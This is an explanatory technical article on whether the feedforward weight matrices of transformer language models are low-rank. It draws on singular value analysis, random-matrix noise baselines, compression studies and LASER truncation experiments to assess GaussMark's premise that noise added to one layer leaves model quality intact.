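# Low-dimensional structure in the feedforward layers of large language models, and what it implies for editing or perturbing them

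## Feedforward layers, singular values and the claim about random noise

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feedforward layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The feedforward layer, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately, using two or three large matrices of learned numbers called weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) states that feedforward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

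Some researchers think that most of what a model has learned in a feedforward weight matrix lies along a few of the matrix's thousands of directions. If they are right, someone compressing a model could discard the other directions, and someone correcting a fact could write into them. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so most of it would fall on the less important ones, where it does little harm. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), a paper on watermarking machine-written text, uses this last idea to explain why its method leaves a model's quality intact.

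### What the layer computes

At each token position the model carries a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. In the original design, a first matrix (the up-projection) widens $x$ to a longer vector, a simple function $f$ acts on every entry of that vector, and a second matrix (the down-projection) brings the result back to $d$ numbers:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

The original transformer used $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, their product. The widened vector usually has $4d$ entries, so the two matrices hold $8d^2$ weights. The attention layer in the same block holds $4d^2$, so the feedforward layer has two thirds of the total.

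Most recent models use a gated form with three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, and the one that spread is SwiGLU. In the notation of *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) it reads

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x)\bigr)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When an entry of the gate is close to zero, it suppresses the matching entry of $W_{\text{up}}x$, even if that entry is large. To offset the weights added by the third matrix, Shazeer shortened the widened vector by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 entries in a model with $d=768$, so both versions have about 4.7 million weights per layer. The average prediction loss on held-out text fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer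 offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the matrices by their now-usual names, gate-, up- and down-projection.

The layer's output does not replace the vector that came in. The block adds it on:

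$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{FFN}(N(h))$$

where $N$ rescales the vector to a standard size. This addition is the residual connection. It limits what a change to one feedforward matrix can do at that point in the network. If somebody adds a noise matrix $E$ to the down-projection, and $a$ is the widened vector that reaches it, the block's output shifts by exactly $Ea$, while $h$ passes through untouched. Noise in the gate- or up-projection takes a less direct route, since it first goes through the gating product. Either way, the shift then travels on to every later block.

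### The layer as a memory

One influential reading treats the two-matrix layer as a store of key-value pairs. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $c_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The formula above is then the same thing as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\; c_i$$

Each key $k_i$ measures how well the input matches some pattern, and the resulting score sets how much of the value $c_i$ the layer adds to its output. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces this observation to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. Geva and colleagues added an analysis of what the pairs contain. They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, sampled 160 keys, and gave annotators the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text that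 ends in a time range or text about television shows. Lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while upper layers responded more often to topics.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the paired key. In the upper layers, this happened for up to 3.5% of the key-value pairs, against 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, it happened for almost none. The pairs also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single pair.

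The key-value reading carries over to current architectures. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied it to gated layers in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On standard interpretability scores, the layers' own key-value pairs did about as well as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into recognisable features. Researchers dispute whether the pairs hold knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) separates the finding that keys respond to shallow patterns from the later, more ambitious thesis that they store facts, such as Ottawa being Canada's capital. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports "routing infrastructure, not fact storage" after testing that thesis on GPT-2.

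A feedforward layer can have thousands of keys that all lie close to a subspace spanned by a few directions. In the model that Geva's group studied, each layer has 4,096 keys, and each key is a vector of 1,024 numbers, so the keys cannot all be orthogonal to each other. They could lie close to a fifty-dimensional subspace or spread over the whole space. To tell which, one needs the singular values of the key matrix as well as the number of keys.

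### Singular values on a small matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$, produces one output direction $u_i$, and has a strength $s_i\ge 0$, its singular value:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A 2×2 case shows it in full:

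$$\begin{pmatrix}12 & 4\\ 11 & 12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}9.6 & 7.2\\ 12.8 & 9.6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2.4 & -3.2\\ -1.8 & 2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component takes the input direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$ to the output direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and stretches it by 20. The second takes $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ to $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and stretches it by 5. For example, multiplying the matrix by $(0.8,\,0.6)$ gives $(12,\,16)$, which is 20 times $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The singular values are these stretch factors, 20 and 5.

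The singular values give two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the length of the matrix when its entries are read as one long vector, and its square equals the sum of the squared singular values. In the example, $144+16+121+144=425=20^2+5^2$, so the norm is about 20.6. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, here 20, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

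A low-rank approximation keeps the top $k$ components and drops the rest. A classical theorem shows that no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to the original. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) credits the Frobenius-norm version to Schmidt in 1907 and Eckart and Young in 1936, and credits Mirsky with extending it in 1960 to a family of norms that includes the spectral norm. In the Frobenius norm, the squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Keeping only the first component of the small matrix gives a squared error of 25 out of 425, about 6%. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), the paper behind the rank-reduction method LASER, calls the weak components "higher-order", which may confuse readers who expect "higher" to mean "stronger".

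### Counting directions

The strict rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This number is of very little use for learned weights. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) point out in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that square matrices with a singular value of exactly zero make up a vanishing share of all real matrices, so a matrix of real-valued weights will almost always have full rank. Researchers therefore use one of several measures of *effective* rank, which give less weight to weak components.

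The stable rank divides the squared Frobenius norm by the squared spectral norm. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, computes it for gate-, up- and down-projections:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

The entropy-based effective rank, which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) credits to Roy and Vetterli, first turns the singular values into shares $p_i = s_i/\sum_j s_j$ and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

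$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The stable rank and the entropy-based rank both equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and both equal the full rank when all singular values are equal. Between these extremes they differ. For the small matrix, the stable rank is $425/400\approx 1.06$, while the shares 0.8 and 0.2 give an entropy-based rank of 1.65. The stable rank never exceeds the entropy-based rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) and Thibeault and colleagues both state. A slight perturbation of the matrix barely changes the stable rank but can sharply change the strict rank.

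Stable rank and entropy-based rank can differ greatly for large matrices. For example, suppose a matrix has 1,024 components, one of strength 10 and the others all of strength 1. Its stable rank is about 11, but its entropy-based rank is about 1,010. Depending on the measure used, the same matrix could be described as low-dimensional or nearly full rank without any error in the calculation. A report of "low effective rank" therefore needs to state its definition before it can be compared with another.

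### The claim in three steps

GaussMark adds a small amount of random noise to one feedforward matrix and later tests whether a text bears statistical traces of that noise. The noise is isotropic and Gaussian, meaning that each entry of the matrix gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Block and colleagues argue briefly, in three steps, that a single layer is a good place for the noise.

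1. Much of the learned signal in a language model's feedforward layers "resides in a low-dimensional manifold".
2. Noise added to a single layer is therefore "likely almost orthogonal to the underlying signal".
3. The noise therefore leaves the model's quality intact.

In the second step, two matrices are orthogonal when their Frobenius inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. They are "almost" orthogonal when that sum is small compared with the product of their Frobenius norms. The word "manifold" in the first step is less precise. It usually includes curved surfaces, but the SVD finds only flat subspaces, which is why Balzano and colleagues leave manifolds out of their survey. Since the second step relies on orthogonality, it is natural to read "manifold" here as a flat subspace.

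The passage cites "recent empirical studies" for the first step but doesn't name them. They are probably among the works cited elsewhere in the paper. The introduction cites four works as evidence that models withstand small changes to their weights. One is LASER, in which Sharma and colleagues removed weak components from single matrices and sometimes saw accuracy rise. The others are a study of quantization (rounding weights to fewer bits) by Gong and colleagues, a pruning method by Sun and colleagues, and LoRA by Hu and colleagues, which fine-tunes a model by adding a trainable low-rank matrix to a frozen one. In a later section, on a variant of GaussMark that adds noise only to the weak components, the paper claims that the top components matter most for a model's predictions. There it cites LASER and LoRA again, along with three methods that build on LoRA (QLoRA, LQ-LoRA and MiLoRA)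 and a survey of efficient fine-tuning.

LASER bears directly on the first step because it intervenes on the components of trained feedforward matrices. LoRA is less directly relevant because it restricts only the *update* to low rank and leaves the original matrix unchanged. As Balzano and colleagues note, the sum of the two will generally not have low rank.

### Three things that can be low-dimensional

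"Low-dimensional" is ambiguous here, and the ambiguity affects every later step. Balzano and colleagues warn that "low-rank structure" in deep learning refers to several distinct phenomena, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* computes separate effective ranks for weights, gradients and features. For noise in a feedforward matrix, the analysis must distinguish the matrix itself, the inputs that reach it, and the sensitivity of the model's output to it. The 2×2 matrix from above is enough to show how these can differ.

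A weight matrix is low-dimensional when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. We can check this from the weights alone, without running the model. The small matrix roughly qualifies because its top singular component accounts for 94% of its squared Frobenius norm.

Over real text, the vectors that reach a matrix may vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. The activation covariance matrix describes how much a layer's inputs vary in each direction. Suppose every input to the small matrix lay along $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. Dropping the weaker component would still remove only 6% of the squared norm, but the remaining matrix would send every input to zero. Xu makes the same point about compression. Plain truncation of the SVD minimises the error in the weights, $\|W-W'\|_F$, but the error that matters in operation is the error in the outputs for inputs that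 actually occur. Newer methods such as ASVD and SVD-LLM use sample inputs to correct for this.

**The sensitivity of the output.** Even a change that alters what a layer produces may have no effect on the model's predictions, if later layers make no use of the difference. Suppose that nothing after the small matrix depended on its second output number. One could then replace the second row, $(11,\,12)$, with anything at all, although that row holds 265 of the 425 units of squared norm. To measure sensitivity one needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of a text changes as each weight moves. Block and colleagues themselves use it in deriving their detection test. For a prompt $x$, a text $y$, weights $\theta$ and small noise $\xi$,

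$$\log p_{\theta+\xi}(y\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \langle \xi,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rangle$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of the noise and the gradient. For isotropic noise, it has mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the gradient's length. The Fisher information is the average of products of gradient entries over text the model generates, and it measures how fast the output distribution changes in each direction of weight space. A model is low-dimensional in this sense when a few directions account for most of that change.

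Sensitivity depends on the inputs, because for a single token the gradient with respect to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the input and a measure of how much the output matters downstream. If no input has a component along some direction, the gradient along that direction is zero, whatever the matrix's singular values. Block and colleagues do not specify whether "the underlying signal" means the weights, the inputs or the sensitivity. The work they cite on top components suggests the weight matrix, but their own approximation for small noise uses the gradient.

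## Whether feedforward weight matrices are in fact low-rank

The GaussMark argument starts from the premise that the learned signal in feedforward layers occupies few dimensions. If "signal" means the weights, we can check this by computing their singular values, but it is hard to decide what to compare them with. Even a matrix of pure noise has unequal singular values, so a decaying spectrum does not by itself show that training has concentrated the weights in a few dimensions.

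### The spectrum of pure noise

Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, $N \ge M$, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the matrix is large, its singular values fill an interval with sharp ends,

$$s_{\pm} = \sigma\,(\sqrt{N} \pm \sqrt{M}),$$

and inside that interval they have the density

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{\pi \sigma^2 M s}\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}.$$

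This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which Martin and Mahoney (2018) used to study trained networks in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They work with the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$, which are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$, so the edges of their distribution are $\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N})^2$.

The key matrices in the model that Geva's group studied measure 4,096 by 1,024. If such a matrix contained only noise with $\sigma = 0.02$, its singular values would range from $0.02 \times (64-32) = 0.64$ to $0.02 \times (64+32) = 1.92$. Its stable rank would be $NM/(\sqrt N+\sqrt M)^2 \approx 455$, less than half of the full 1,024. A stable rank of 450 in a trained matrix of this shape would therefore not be evidence of low-dimensional structure. The baseline also depends on shape. In a square noise matrix, the lower end of the singular value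 range falls to zero and the stable rank is a quarter of the full rank, so square matrices look lower-rank than elongated ones even before training.

Training normally starts from a random matrix, whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Martin and Mahoney model the trained matrix as the sum of a random part and a learned part, $W \simeq W^{\text{rand}} + \Delta^{\text{sig}}$. If the learned part consists of a few strong components, it pushes a few singular values above the law's upper edge and leaves the rest, called the bulk, roughly where they were. They therefore interpret the values above the edge as learned structure. They estimate that chance alone moves the largest eigenvalue by at most about 0.02 for the matrices they studied.

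They retrained LeNet5, a small 1990s network for recognising handwritten digits, and found this pattern in it. In one 2,450-by-500 matrix, most of the 500 eigenvalues fit the law with an upper edge near 3.5, a few lie just beyond the edge, and a handful of clear outliers lie between 5 and about 25. In a 512-by-512 layer of another small image classifier, training roughly doubled the largest eigenvalue and hardly changed the Frobenius norm, which halved the stable rank. The strict rank stayed full in nearly every well-trained network they looked at.

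A singular value inside the bulk is harder to interpret. By a standard result of random matrix theory, a single learned component added to noise produces a singular value beyond the edge of the bulk only if its strength exceeds $\sigma (NM)^{1/4}$. In the 4,096-by-1,024 example that threshold is about 0.91, so a learned component of strength 0.8 would leave no outlier and the spectrum would still look like noise.

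### Spectra without an edge

Martin and Mahoney saw a clean split between bulk and outliers only in small or old networks. In all three fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bulk had no visible edge and ran on into a long tail. They fitted the tails with power laws, in which the density of eigenvalues falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, and got exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Nearly every other large model they examined also had heavy tails, and they speculated that all large, well-optimised networks would.

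A power law has no scale that separates signal from noise. In an ideal one with $\alpha = 3$, the top 1% of components hold 10% of the squared Frobenius norm, the top 10% hold 32%, and the top half hold 71%. Any of these cutoffs for "the signal" would be equally justified. A smaller exponent concentrates more of the norm in the top components (in the ideal case, the top 1% hold 40% at $\alpha = 2.25$), but the curve still has no break.

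Martin and Mahoney associate heavy tails with good training. When they cut the training batch size from 500 to 2 for a small AlexNet-like network, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new images rose. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) go further and tie an exponent of exactly 2 to "ideal" learning. If they are right, the number of "signal" directions counted in the best-trained layers depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

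Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, dispute the power laws. They used the Hill estimator, which tracks the local slope of a distribution's tail on logarithmic axes. A true power law gives a flat stretch, and in most of their networks they found none. Their view of the bulk is also more favourable to the GaussMark premise. They trained a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units on small colour images, and then put one 512-by-512 weight matrix through several tests:

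- They fitted the singular values with a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve. The bulk still followed it after training, with some larger values outside.
- They measured the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In random matrices these gaps follow a universal distribution that does not depend on how the entries were drawn. The trained matrix matched it (p = 0.40).
- They looked at the entries of each singular vector, which in a random matrix look like draws from a normal distribution. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly departed from this.

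The gap test gave the same result for the fully connected layers of AlexNet and two larger image networks. A matrix can have a heavy-tailed histogram and still have randomly spaced neighbouring values, so this result contradicts Martin and Mahoney less directly than it seems to.

Thamm and colleagues conclude that, for image classification, the trained weights consist of a random bulk left over from initialisation plus a low-rank contribution. This result would be the most favourable to Block and colleagues, because the matrix would have full rank but its learned part would have low rank, and "signal in a low-dimensional manifold" would be a fair description.

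These results call for caution because all the networks in the study classify images and because, as Thamm and colleagues point out, passing a test for randomness does not prove that nothing was learned. For example, if a network learns to perfectly imitate another whose weights are random, it has learned every one of its weights, yet its matrices pass all the tests. Later work by Staats and colleagues finds that in transformers, some of the smallest singular values also depart from randomness.

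### Measurements in language models

Most of the evidence on language models comes from attempts to compress them. A rank-$k$ approximation of an $N \times M$ matrix can be stored as two thin factors with $k(N+M)$ numbers, so it saves space only if $k < NM/(N+M)$. For a square matrix, this threshold is half the full rank. For an 11,008 by 4,096 up-projection in LLaMA-2 7B, it is 2,985 components out of 4,096. If the matrices were strongly low-rank, factoring them this way would be an easy way to shrink a model.

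*DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reported that the feedforward matrices of BERT, an early transformer language model, were not easy to approximate with low-rank matrices. The largest half of the singular values made up only about 60% of their total. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, a matrix of pure noise with the same shape, 3,072 by 768, would give about 61%, so by this measure the trained matrices' singular values are spread about as evenly as those of noise. The measure is coarse because it uses unsquared singular values, which gives the many weak components a lot of weight. A handful of strong outliers would barely change it. The result therefore rules out a matrix that is low-rank as a whole, but not one made of noise plus a few learned components.

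Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, compared the matrix types within LLaMA-2 7B. Their method, WeLore, puts the singular values of every matrix on a common scale, sets a single cutoff for the whole model, and keeps only the components above it. They chose a cutoff of 0.175 to remove half of all components across the model. A matrix that keeps fewer than half of its components counts as low-rank.

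At that cutoff, most of the 32 query matrices (which help determine how much each token attends to others) kept fewer than 400 of their 4,096 components. Key matrices compressed about as well. The up- and down-projections kept many more, and Jaiswal and colleagues call them "not low-rank friendly". The gate-projections, however, were among the low-rank matrices. Matrices in the first and last few blocks also compressed better than those in the middle.

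Part of this contrast could come from shape alone. If the common scale sets each matrix's largest singular value to 1, we can work out how many components of a pure-noise matrix would fall below 0.175:

| Matrix in LLaMA-2 7B | Shape | Noise components below the cutoff | Classification by Jaiswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | 4,096 × 4,096 | 22% | low-rank |
| Value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 22% | not low-rank |
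| Gate | 11,008 × 4,096 | 0% | low-rank |
| Up, down | 11,008 × 4,096 (down: transposed) | 0% | not low-rank |

A square shape makes the attention matrices look closer to low-rank, but shape cannot explain the differences between query and value matrices, or between gate- and up-projections, because the matrices in each pair are the same size. The gate-projection has a more concentrated spectrum than the up-projection in the same layer, even though both receive the same input vector, which is a difference that general statements about "the feedforward layer" hide.

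The cutoff also harms the model. On a standard set of web text, LLaMA-2 7B has a perplexity of 7.03. After WeLore removed half of all components, and before any retraining, its perplexity was 1,837. The 400 components that a query matrix keeps are therefore just the ones above a threshold, not the number the model needs. Smaller cuts did less damage, with perplexity rising to 7.13 when WeLore removed 10% of components and 8.28 when it removed 20%. Removing the same share from every matrix was worse, giving 10.58 at 10% and 16.43 at 20%. Under the same uniform cuts, the perplexity of Mistral-7B, another 2023 model, rose from 8.14 to 12.31 and then 78.69. If most components in most matrices were spare, removing the weakest tenth from every matrix should have had little effect.

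These cuts were applied to attention and feedforward matrices together. Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization*, compressed one matrix type at a time in LLaMA-2 7B. Perplexity rose by no more than 2% when they compressed the query or the key matrices by 60%, but it surged when they compressed the value matrices by less than 5%. These rates measure the reduction in stored numbers. By their own conversion from compression rate to rank, 5% compression removes more than half of a square matrix's components, leaving about 1,950 of 4,096. At 60%, a query matrix keeps about 820. Ji and colleagues describe the feedforward matrices as more sensitive to low-rank compression than the attention matrices, which broadly agrees with the spectra.

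The low-rank description fits the weight matrices of up- and down-projections poorly and those of gate-projections rather better. The most detailed of these measurements were made on models released in 2023, so this difference between matrix types may not hold in every newer design.

### Full-rank weights with low-dimensional inputs

Chen and colleagues compressed BERT by taking into account the inputs to its weight matrices. They observed that these vectors, which carry information extracted from natural sentences, lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A low-rank matrix can produce the same outputs as a full-rank one if all the inputs lie in such a subspace.

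Here is a small case:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

All three singular values of $W$ equal 3, so no direction is weaker than any other. Dropping any one component removes a third of the squared Frobenius norm, and the SVD gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. Now suppose that the first two numbers of every input are equal, so that inputs have the form $(a, a, b)$. The output is then $(a+2b,\ 4a-b,\ a+2b)$, and the matrix

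$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & -1\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

gives exactly the same output. $W'$ has rank 2, since its first two columns are identical. It differs from $W$ by a third of the squared norm, and for these inputs the difference has no effect. Dropping the input direction $(0,0,1)$ instead would have removed just as much of the norm and lost every trace of $b$.

Real inputs do not lie exactly in a subspace, so Chen and colleagues minimise the error over a sample. They collect input vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$ and look for the rank-$k$ matrix $M$ that minimises

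$$\|WX - WMX\|_F^2.$$

The solution amounts to truncating the SVD of the outputs $WX$, whereas ordinary compression truncates the SVD of $W$. On one sentence-comparison task, this made BERT 1.92 times faster and lowered its accuracy by 1.5%.

Yu and Wu's *Compressing Transformers: Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!* (2023) made the contrast better known. The "features" are the vectors that pass between the matrices. Yu and Wu ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through DeiT-B, a transformer for image classification. In each block, they counted the directions needed to retain 90% of the variation in the features and compared this with the count for the weights. The matrices' outputs needed a smaller share of directions than the inputs or the weights did. They then compressed the model by projecting each matrix's output onto its main directions. Using a sample of 2,000 unlabelled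 images, they removed a third of the parameters and lost 0.23% in accuracy.

It makes sense that the outputs are the most concentrated. If $C$ is the covariance of the inputs to a matrix $W$, the covariance of its outputs is $WCW^\top$, so unevenness in the weights compounds unevenness in the inputs. The outputs can therefore be strongly low-dimensional even when the weights and inputs are each only moderately uneven.

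Later compression papers report the same contrast in language models. Ji and colleagues observed it in the mainstream models of 2024. Sy, Cerisara and Illina (2024), in *Lillama*, found that activations had far lower stable ranks than weights in Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-Mamba (the last of which is not a transformer). Stable rank probably exaggerates the gap. It divides by the largest squared singular value, so if all activation vectors share a large constant part, that one direction can bring the stable rank close to 1 even when the activations vary in many other directions. Yu and Wu avoid this problem by using the covariance, which subtracts the mean first.

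Sy and colleagues also replaced weight matrices in three models with truncated SVDs, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to between about 7,000 and 46,000. They then trained the low-rank matrices on about two million tokens to reproduce the original layers' activations, and perplexity fell to between 7 and 16. Evidently, low-rank matrices could preserve most of the function of the layers they compressed, even though the truncated SVDs, which are the low-rank matrices closest to the original weights, did not.

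Yu and Wu's 90% counts cover only the first matrix of the feedforward layer, the up-projection, and not the second, the down-projection. The down-projection receives its input after a nonlinear function, which can add dimensions. If the vectors $x$ all lie in a plane, the vectors $W_{\text{up}}x$ lie in a plane too. But ReLU switches each entry on at a different angle within that plane, so the resulting vectors can span hundreds of dimensions. Low-dimensional inputs to the layer therefore do not guarantee low-dimensional inputs to the down-projection, which have to be measured separately.

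### Why training might favour few directions

One could still defend the GaussMark premise by separating the finished matrix from what training added to it. Write the trained matrix as

$$W_T = W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ is the random starting point. If $\Delta W$ has rank 50 and $W_0$ has rank 1,024, then $W_T$ has rank at least 974, with perhaps a few outliers in its spectrum. This is the picture that Thamm and colleagues drew for image networks, and LoRA builds the same structure on purpose. So a flat spectrum does not refute the idea that training writes into few directions.

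Jaiswal and colleagues review two theoretical reasons to expect that feedforward weight matrices might be low-rank. First, they credit Ongie and Willett with showing that training a two-layer ReLU network on data from a $d$-dimensional manifold reduces the rank of its weight matrices to $d$ or less. Second, gradient descent with weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at every step) tends towards low-rank solutions.

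Their own explanation rests on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction of weight space. Suppose that the Hessian has $r$ large eigenvalues and that a clear gap separates them from the rest. Let $U_t$ hold the $r$ corresponding directions at step $t$, and let $G_t$ be the gradient. Under several further assumptions about the loss and the architecture, they prove that

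$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|(I-U_tU_t^\top)G_t\|}{\|G_t\|}=0.$$

Plain gradient descent shrinks the part of the gradient outside those $r$ directions by a constant factor at each step, so that part becomes negligible. Late in training, the weights move almost entirely within a small subspace whose directions stop changing.

This does not yet show that the matrices are low-rank, because each of the $r$ directions lies in the space of all weights and is itself an entire matrix. For example, the multiples of the identity matrix form a one-dimensional subspace, but all of them except zero have full rank. A gradient confined to a few directions in weight space can therefore still produce a full-rank update. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while practitioners usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight separately and in general does not preserve low rank.

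The link between stable gradient directions and low-rank weights is mainly empirical. Jaiswal and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter LLaMA-style model for 25,000 steps with Adam and compared gradient directions between successive checkpoints. Matrices whose gradient directions settled quickly developed low-rank structure early, and it grew more pronounced as training continued. The down-projection of one middle layer, whose gradient directions did not settle, never became low-rank. In LLaMA-2 7B, the Hessian gap was clear for query, key and gate matrices and much less so for value, up- and down-projections. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the gate concentrates its gradients by amplifying only a few features at a time, while the down-projection dilutes them by squeezing a wide vector into a narrow one.

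Jaiswal and colleagues observed that updates to the up- and down-projections tended to spread over many directions rather than settle into a few. This is evidence against the idea that the flat spectra of these matrices are mostly noise left over from initialization, with a small learned part on top. Leftover noise may also be a poor explanation for models that train for a long time with weight decay. If each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 0.99997, for example, only 5% of the starting matrix remains after 100,000 steps. Random variation in the gradients adds new noise, so part of the flat spectrum may still be meaningless, but training probably produced much of the high rank in these two matrices.

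## What happens when the weak components are removed

A matrix's singular values do not show which of its components the model uses. To find out, researchers delete components from a trained model and measure what changes. The best-known experiment of this kind is LASER, which Block and colleagues cite. In it, models unexpectedly became more accurate on some tasks after losing 99% of the components of one feedforward matrix.

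### How LASER works

Sharma and colleagues define an intervention by the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction $\rho$ of the full rank to keep.

1. Replace the chosen matrix, for example the up-projection in the last layer, with its low-rank approximation. With $\rho = 0.01$, a matrix of rank 4,096 keeps 40 components. All other weights stay as they are, and there is no retraining.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on 20% of the questions for a task.
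3. Repeat for other choices, pick the one with the highest accuracy, and test it on the remaining 80%.

The researchers tried every matrix type on one dataset, then restricted the search to the two feedforward matrices, where the gains were largest. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so searching both matrices in each layer over seven values of $\rho$ gives 392 candidates per task. The separate test questions guard against choosing a candidate that did well by luck. Still, each reported gain comes from the best truncation found for one task, and many of the other candidates may have had no effect or done harm.

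### Gains and losses

CounterFact is a set of 65,757 prompts about facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. GPT-J answered 13.1% of them correctly before truncation and 24.0% after the best single-matrix truncation, which kept 1% of the rank of the up-projection in the last layer. When Sharma and colleagues truncated matrices in several layers, accuracy rose to 29.2%.

Truncating the up-projection in early layers increased the loss on CounterFact, but truncating it in layers from about 20 onwards reduced the loss. Attention matrices also tolerated heavy truncation, but this improved accuracy only a little.

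GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often each fact's subject and answer appear together in it. Truncation helped most on facts that appear rarely. They interpret truncation as a kind of denoising that makes weakly learned facts accessible. General prediction got slightly worse, with perplexity on the Pile rising from 4.8 to 5.0 when they truncated up-projections and to 4.9 when they truncated down-projections.

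They repeated the search on eight tasks with GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in masked words. In two of the 24 combinations accuracy did not improve, and in six the loss on the correct answers got worse. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 | 5.78 | 5.05 |
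| GPT-J, multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| GPT-J, gender from a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| RoBERTa, profession from a biography | 64.5 | 72.5 | 4.91 | 6.44 |
| RoBERTa, true or false (TruthfulQA) | 56.2 | 56.2 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2, true or false (TruthfulQA) | 50.5 | 56.2 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Accuracy and loss can move in opposite directions. In the gender task, an answer counts as correct if the model gives the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, even if both probabilities are tiny. The loss depends on how probable the right label is. For GPT-J, the typical probability of the right label fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%, while accuracy rose by 26.6 percentage points.

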